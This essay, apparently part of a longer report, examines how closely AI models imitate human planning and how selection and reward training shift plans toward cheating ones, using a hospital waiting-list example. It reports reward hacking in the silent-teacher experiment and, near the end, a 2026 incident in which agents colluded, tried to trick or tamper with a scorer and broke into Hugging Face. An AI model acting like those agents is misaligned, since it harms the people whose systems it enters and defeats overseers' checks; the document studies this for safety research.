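Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it receives. They chose the four tasks it predicted best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the list of earlier choices. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat an answer.

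The result with the list of choices supports this. The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence, because the record showed participants pressing other keys, and a good predictor should infer that they were not following the instruction. As Liu and Ding point out, Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than without them, so it uses them to some extent.

Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Centaur's training did not reward matching people on these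 measures, since it learned which key people pressed and not how long they took.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not. Binz and colleagues had checked that the finished model is specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with only 35%. A method that can fit many kinds of data may still produce a model that imitates people well. For the hospital, it matters more whether the model still imitates people well in situations that the data did not cover than whether it offers a psychological theory.

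### Imitating chess players

Chess gives researchers far more data, and it clearly separates human-like play from good play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a neural network based on the chess program AlphaZero but trained to predict human players' moves. It came in nine versions for different ratings, from 1100 (fairly weak) to 1900 (strong amateurs). Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the version for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of players rated 1100. No version of the much stronger engines Stockfish and Leela exceeded 46% at any human level tested.

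Each version of Maia predicted moves best for players near its own rating and became steadily less accurate for players rated further away. A model that imitates hospital managers might likewise predict a first-year deputy's plans well and those of a director with 20 years' experience badly.

Adding tree search to Maia made its predictions worse, even though human players also search, presumably because the search found good moves that the players had missed. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they needed tree search to predict people's moves well in four-in-a-row. Their search probably helped because it included noise and oversights fitted to people. Giving a model a method that people use is therefore not enough to make its choices more human, and leaving that method out can make them match human choices better.

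Later work has improved the predictions. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single network trained on 169 million games, and also tested whether its predictions were coherent across skill levels. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia. It criticises Maia for not explicitly modelling the thinking behind people's moves, so its result suggests that modelling the process in a more human way can sometimes improve the predictions too.

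### Models as they come

Most users sample plans from a general assistant not fitted to records of human choices. Liu and co-authors (2024) found that language models assume people are more rational than they really are. In a stylised example from the Centaur paper, a participant chooses a certain 3 points over an 80% chance of 4 points, which is worth 3.2 points on average. A model that assumed people maximise their average winnings would predict the wrong choice.

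This bias could be harmful in the hospital. Plans C and D are the most likely to meet the target as measured, so a model that overestimates how consistently managers choose whatever works will also overestimate how often they cheat. Training on real choices should reduce the error, because people in the records pass up options that look better in theory.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the 2026 comparison of base and post-trained models, measured how well models predict people's responses in general, so it does not show whether newer assistants share this bias.

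Assistants also seem to vary less than people. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested many models with questionnaires and games from fields such as psychology and economics, and found groups of models more cooperative and more alike than human groups. Karouzos and colleagues' finding that post-training removed about two thirds of a model's variety also suggests this. Neither study compared a set of model plans with a set of human plans for the same project, so we can only cautiously expect a hundred plans from one assistant to be more alike than plans from a hundred managers.

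Lack of variety can be dangerous even if each plan is as good as a human one. Suppose any plan has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If a hundred hospitals follow plans written independently by a hundred managers, about five will have a flawed plan. If all hundred follow the same plan from a model, there is a 95% chance that none will and a 5% chance that all will. The average number of flawed plans is the same, but if all hundred hospitals fail at once, no neighbouring hospital can take their patients.

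### Plans that look human and do not work

A plan is valid if each step is possible when it is reached and the goal is met after the last step. Earlier language models often failed to produce valid plans, and some researchers concluded that a system that writes one token at a time cannot do the systematic searching and backtracking that planning requires. Chen and colleagues contrast this view with reasoning models' strong results in programming contests, mathematics and strategy games. Low scores from 2023 or 2024 are now a poor guide to what current models can do.

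In the four-in-a-row tournament, the open model GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium effort, with the same weights. But it did not plan more like an experienced person at high effort, since no model in the analysis made good use of its deeper look-ahead.

A plan can resemble human work at every step and still fail. Suppose each of the 20 steps in a plan for evening clinics has a 95% chance of being workable, independently of the others. A manager would find about 19 of the steps sensible, but the chance that all 20 work is 36%.

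Making plans more valid can also make them less like human plans. Stockfish plays far better chess than people do, but it fails to predict their moves. In the hospital example, the average human plan has only a 13% chance of meeting the target, so a model whose plans did better would have to differ from people in what it proposed, how often it proposed it, or how well it worked out the details.

### Conditions that raise measured likeness

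Fitting a model to human choices has the largest effect in these studies. Centaur's advantage over Llama was about 0.20 standard deviations, somewhat more than the advantage of base models over their post-trained versions in the 2026 comparison. Both effects are small, and the ranking is rough because the experiments differ. Centaur's gain is also mostly in predicting human choices. When each model played by itself on the task where the slot machines swap, Llama behaved more like the reference player than Centaur did.

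The prompt matters most when it contains the person's own earlier choices, because the model can then continue that person's pattern. Accurate instructions also helped Centaur on all four tasks that Liu and Ding tested. Giving a model a hospital manager's past decisions would probably make its plans match the manager's more closely than telling it to plan like a manager, although none of these studies tested that with plans.

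A temperature of 1 is the natural setting for a model fitted to human data, but it can't restore variety that training has removed. Namazova and colleagues used this setting, and in some runs Centaur still got stuck choosing the same machine.

Models usually match people more closely on familiar tasks. Centaur did worse than a specialised model on the card-sorting test it had never seen, but it did well when a third slot machine was added, which suggests that having familiar parts matters more than whether the whole task is new. Almost all of this evidence comes from choices made in seconds from a short list of options. A year-long plan for a hospital waiting list isn't chosen from a short list, and hospitals rarely ask many managers to each write a plan for the same building, so there is little human data for fitting or checking a model.

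## How selecting for success changes the plans

Most people ask a model for several plans and pick the one most likely to work, instead of carrying out the first. A developer may do something similar in advance by rewarding the model for plans that score well. Both apply selection pressure, which means filtering plans or training the model by a measure of success. Even if a human might have written each of the original plans, the mix left after selection can be very unlike what people propose.

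### Choosing the plans that work

Suppose a model has learned exactly how likely the hospital managers are to produce each plan. A program draws plans from the model one at a time, tests each in a reliable simulator, and returns the first that halves the measured waiting list. It needs about eight draws on average, since 13% of human plans succeed. The plan it returns is a sample from the human distribution conditioned on success.

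Another program draws 16 plans and returns the one most likely to meet the target. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of draws.

| Plan | As people propose it | Conditioned on success | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hire staff | 70% | 27% | 0.3% |
| B: redesign scheduling | 25% | 38% | 44% |
| C: falsify the list | 4.9% | 34% | 54% |
| D: seize the booking system | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

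In the last column, C or D wins whenever at least one of them is among the 16 draws. The chance that neither is drawn is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so a harmful plan wins 56% of the time, although only one human plan in twenty is harmful.

A user can get a similar effect without writing a program. A prompt that begins "The following plan halved the list" asks a good predictor for plans conditioned on success, at least if people who write such sentences are usually telling the truth. (This is separate from the risk that a prompt for a brilliant plan makes an AI the likeliest author.)

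The harm in this example comes from the measure. If the target were the number of patients treated, C and D would never meet it, and best-of-16 would return B 99% of the time. Patients would be better off, but the selected plans would still be very unlike those of the managers, who propose B a quarter of the time.

### How far selection moves a distribution

Researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each plan, take the number of times likelier it is in the new distribution than in the old one, and then take the natural logarithm of that number. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over plans drawn from the new distribution:

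KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(plan) × ln[Q(plan) / P(plan)]

P is the old distribution, Q is the new one, and the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if Q ever produces a plan that P never does. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. In the hospital case, conditioning on success moves the plans 0.58 nats from the human distribution, and best-of-16 moves them 1.58 nats.

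Conditioning on success can make a plan at most 1 / P(success) times as likely. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each plan's probability by P(success | plan) / P(success), and the numerator is at most one. The average logarithm of this factor therefore can't exceed −ln P(success), which for the hospital is −ln 0.13, or 2.04 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the limit is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for 16 draws. The formula comes from the case where there are so many different plans that no two draws are ever the same. If a plan's rank *u* is the share of plans that it beats, selection makes that plan n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning plans gives the limit.

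Many researchers had used the formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far lower when the same output keeps turning up. In the paper's example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws a user takes, while the formula's value grows without limit.

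A change in the plans can be dangerous even when the divergence is small. If D alone could meet the target, conditioning on success would raise its probability from 0.1% to 100%, with a divergence of 6.9 nats. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 selects D 63% of the time, and the formula gives a divergence of just 5.9 nats. The benefit of extra draws is also limited. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 raises that ceiling only from 94% to 99.9%, but makes D 40 times as likely to be selected.

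### Quantilisers

One response is to limit the selection. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system called a quantiliser. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely people are to take each one, ranks the actions by expected success, and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the idea was to get some of the benefit of searching for the best action without the tendency to find strange shortcuts.

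With q = 0.1 and the managers' plans as the trusted distribution, the top tenth contains all of D (0.1%), all of C (4.9%) and enough of B to fill the remaining 5%. The quantiliser therefore returns B half the time, C 49% of the time and D 1% of the time. When q = 1, it imitates the managers. When q is close to zero, it always returns D.

The guarantee holds because the quantiliser only rescales the probabilities within the top fraction, so no plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Expected harm can't rise by more than this factor either, provided harm is never negative. Suppose plan C does one unit of harm, D does 100, and A and B do none. The managers' plans then do 0.149 units on average and the quantiliser's do 1.49, exactly ten times as much. MIRI reports that no other strategy does better under the same limit on harm.

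The limit is a multiple of the harm that people would do, so it gives little protection against plans that are very rare and extremely harmful. Suppose that one human plan in a billion would kill everybody, and that people follow ten million plans a year. The chance of disaster is about 1% a year if the plans come from humans, but it can be nearly 10% if they come from a quantiliser with q = 0.1, even though the guarantee still holds. The trusted distribution must also be accurate for these rare plans, where a model's errors are hardest to notice.

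The risk grows when a quantiliser makes repeated decisions. If it ranks whole 20-week plans, it can make a disastrous plan ten times as likely. If it chooses separately each week, it can multiply the probability by ten each time, making a sequence of 20 bad choices up to 10²⁰ times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

MIRI also considers the objection that a system designed to seek only a good enough result might build another that maximises. A quantiliser should avoid this if people would find such a step bizarre, which was reasonable to assume of hospital managers in 2015. By 2026, a manager might well propose "give the target to an AI agent and let it work out the rest", and that plan could rank near the top.

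Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found another gap in the guarantee, which holds when the measure overlooks only harms but fails when it can also overlook benefits of any size. Suppose hiring staff (A) has an unmeasured benefit of one unit, because it lets exhausted nurses rest, and falsifying the list does ten units of unmeasured harm. Ignoring any unmeasured effects of the other plans, the managers' proposals do slightly more good than harm because A is so common. The quantiliser discards A because it scores poorly, and the remaining proposals do 4.9 units of harm on average.

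Carey also tried quantilisers on three simple simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but they did not reliably beat plain imitation. The strictest quantiliser clearly beat the imitator with the hopping robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator on the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers may have done worse because they had only a limited set of demonstrations to learn from.

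### Reward training with a penalty for straying

Reinforcement learning applies the selection during training. When developers add a penalty for straying from the base model, training aims for the largest possible value of

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where β sets how much reward it takes to justify one nat of change. Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies each output's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training only approximates this.

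If the reward is a hospital plan's chance of meeting the target, β = 1 leaves the plans fairly close to the managers', with C at 10% and D at 0.2%. At β = 0.2, C rises to 72% and D to 2.3%. At β = 0.1, almost none of the plans are honest. The penalty discourages rare plans, but a developer who wants better scores will be tempted to lower β. Scores improve here mainly because the model produces more cheating plans.

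KL divergence is nonetheless a better restraint than some obvious alternatives. The developer could instead limit the share of probability that may move between plans, the measure used above to compare a model's plans with the managers'. With a limit of five percentage points, the best-scoring change would move five points from A to D, making D 51 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the model started as a perfect copy of a trustworthy human. A KL penalty at least weighs heavily against making a plan many times as likely, and it rules out any plan that the base model would never produce.

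### Why staying near an imitator is not staying near a human

Cohen and colleagues argue that a base model's imperfect imitation of people undermines the penalty. Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence can be small from an agent to a model and from a person to that model, yet large from the agent to the person. Suppose an honest manager would never choose plan D. Her record can't rule D out, so a model trained on it gives D a probability of 1% and otherwise matches her exactly. The model imitates her very well, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats from the manager to the model. Now suppose reward training produces an agent that chooses D half the time. The agent's divergence from the model is 1.6 nats, about as far as best-of-16 moved the hospital plans, but its divergence from the manager is infinite because she would never choose D.

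Training an imitator makes the divergence from the human to the imitator small, but it doesn't stop the imitator from giving some probability to actions the human would never take. An agent looking for reward can use those actions.

They also prove a stronger result about an ideal imitator that gives shorter programs more weight, as a Solomonoff inductor does. For each program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, and then maximises the reward. Both programs fit the data equally well, so no amount of it can change their relative weights. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program's weight stays at about a millionth of the shorter one's.

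Someone who only sampled plans from this imitator would almost never see that behaviour. But an agent trained for reward can wait for the unprecedented event and then switch to maximising. The switch uses about 14 nats in this example, and the agent uses no more however long it continues. The number of extra digits should be small because "maximise the total reward" is a short instruction and the event only has to be easy to describe, such as the first week after a hospital merges with its neighbour.

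More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that is still new takes more digits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues show that in the long run the number of digits grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions absent from enormous datasets.

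This is compatible with the case for the safety of imitation made by Cohen and Hutter, who worked on both papers. They argued that training is unlikely to produce a system that imitates people on familiar tasks and optimises on unfamiliar ones. An imitator that gives such behaviour a probability of one in a million may be safe to sample from and still be a poor restraint on an agent that is looking for that behaviour.

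The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build. It shows that a bad way of acting exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. Its relevance to language models therefore depends on whether they are similarly slow to rule out simple, inhuman behaviour.

### The silent teacher

To test this, Cohen and colleagues had the open language model Mixtral write conversations between a teacher and a student. The base model played the student, and an agent trained from it by reinforcement learning played the teacher. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. The researchers capped how far the agent could stray from the base model at a total of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation, instead of penalizing it for straying.

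With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing as the teacher, though one might expect constant encouragement. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies take up hardly any text, so the teacher could collect a great many of them. The agent used much of its 20 nats at the start to establish a pattern of silence. After that, more silence was likely under the base model, so continuing took very few nats. The agent even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success.

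A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent differed more from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, as their argument predicts. When comparing the conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

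The averages that developers often watch would not have revealed the problem. In longer conversations, the same total budget allows less divergence per token on average, yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

The experiment had only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to get much reward. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their whole argument. The theorem relies on behaviour that is simple *because* all it does is maximise reward, whereas silence happens to be both simple and well rewarded. Silence is also much less extreme than a takeover. But the experiment does support the claim that reward training can lead an agent to find simple behaviours that an imitator has failed to rule out, and then do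 them nearly all the time.

They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps every model of the human that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose one model of the manager gives A 70% and B 30%, and another gives A 60%, B 38% and D 2%. The cautious imitator gives A 60%, B 30% and D 0%, and in the remaining 10% of cases it asks a human what to do. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, so an agent that stays close to the imitator must stay at least as close to the human.

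Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator should need to ask less often as it learns. But nobody knows a practical way to build one, and a system whose behavior stays this close to people's might not do much better than they do.

### Search that stays human-like

In games, unlike in the results so far, trying to improve on human plans sometimes makes them more human. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added a search through possible continuations to the chess network Maia. The search favoured moves that led to better positions but penalised departures from Maia's predictions.

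Maia's developers had found that search made its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues found that this depended on how strongly the search favoured human moves. With a suitable setting, the version for players rated about 1900 predicted 54.3% of their moves, up from 53.2% without search. When the search favoured human moves less strongly than this, accuracy dropped to 52.4%. For players rated about 1100, the best setting gained only 0.2 percentage points, presumably because weaker players look ahead less. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. In both chess and Go, the network with search also won more than 85% of its games against the network alone.

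Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In a version without messages between players, a search method kept fairly close to human moves predicted people's moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a looser constraint, the search both scored about 5% more than unconstrained search and predicted people's moves better. Two systems trained by reinforcement learning without such a constraint predicted only 29% and 38% of human moves.

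These results are good evidence that selection can preserve likeness to human planning, but they come from conditions that favor that outcome. The search selected for winning, which the human players also wanted, so it tended to correct mistakes that stronger human players also make less often. The rules of chess don't allow anything like plan D, since a program can't win by seizing the board. The search was also modest. In chess and Go it ran 50 simulations per move, and in Diplomacy it looked one turn ahead and chose among at most 30 likely actions for each player.

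Jacob and colleagues also mainly counted how often the system's top-ranked move matched a person's, which shows very little about moves that people almost never make.

For the hospital, the games suggest that light selection by a good measure might make an average manager's plans resemble an excellent manager's. When success is measured by the number of patients treated, conditioning the managers' plans on success gives 41% A and 59% B, which is a believable set of proposals from a group of better managers. Heavy selection by the length of the list gives plans that resemble only those of a group of people who mostly cheat.

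### What the reward looks for

Paul Christiano has given a reason to think imitation is safer than training with human feedback. An imitator won't deliberately produce actions that the demonstrator wouldn't, while a model trained for reward may find very creative ways to get it, some of them harmful.

An imitator makes mistakes, some of which could be serious, but nothing steers them towards whatever scores well. In the teacher experiment, silence was a rare quirk of the base model until training rewarded it.

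Christiano distinguished this from the claim that reward training makes deceptive alignment more likely, which he thought was the concern of most people who worry about reward training. He said he did not know the precise argument for that claim. Some people cited a model trained with human feedback that, when asked, said it did not want to be shut down, but he did not think it was reasonable to read this as evidence for the claim.

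His own reason requires only an imperfect reward and effective training, not a hidden goal. In the hospital example, nobody wants to hurt patients, but the target is a count of names.

### What reward training does to plans and reasoning

Direct evidence about plans is scarce. Post-trained models predict people's behaviour slightly worse than base models do, and Binz and colleagues found the largest gap in studies of language processing and of reasoning, which is the closer of the two to planning. The gap has widened while base models have become better at predicting people with each generation, so it doesn't indicate that newer models contain less information about human behaviour.

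Adding a description of the participant to the prompt did not improve predictions about individuals, so asking an assistant to plan like a particular manager probably does little to undo what post-training has changed. These results don't separate the effect of reward from that of the rest of post-training.

By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost little of its variety from reinforcement learning alone. But variety is a poor measure of selection pressure. Conditioning the managers' plans on success makes the harmful plans seven times as likely, even though it spreads the probability more evenly across A, B and C.

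Rewards can also change the reasoning a model writes before its plan. Training that scores only the final result does not directly reward a model for writing the steps as a person would. Some examples come from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The agents often reasoned in clipped fragments, such as "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." The investigators could follow most of this reasoning, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they were unsure what parts of some passages meant. A hospital could have the same difficulty checking why a model chose a plan.

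### The agents and the scorer

The incident also bears on Christiano's reason, because it shows what the agents' plans were aimed at. OpenAI was testing the agents on automatically scored security tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many began looking for ways to get a passing score without doing the task.

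About 700 agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, reports that the most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that the whole group could use. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and they only rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

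This looks a lot like plans C and D. The agents first tried to falsify the result, and when they thought the scorer would detect this, they broke into another system. (They were wrong, because OpenAI had not included the check they were trying to get past.) The impossible tasks matter too, because if no honest plan can succeed, conditioning on success leaves only the dishonest ones, however rare they were at the start. A manager who had to halve the waiting list by tomorrow would also have no honest way to succeed, but she could tell the board that it can't be done.

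The investigation does not show that reward training caused any of this. How the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope, and the researchers had no access to the main model, an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. They inferred the agents' motives mostly from written reasoning, which may not be what determined the agents' actions. They also relied heavily on AI systems to analyse this reasoning because there was so much of it.

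Some agents also knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This fits poorly with the simplest account, in which training had taught each agent to maximise its own score. The agents may have learned to value success on such tasks in general. People also sacrifice themselves for a group and cheat on tests, so the agents may instead have been continuing a familiar human story about a team of hackers.

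Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same impossible task to a model before and after reward training and counting how often each version reports that the task can't be done.
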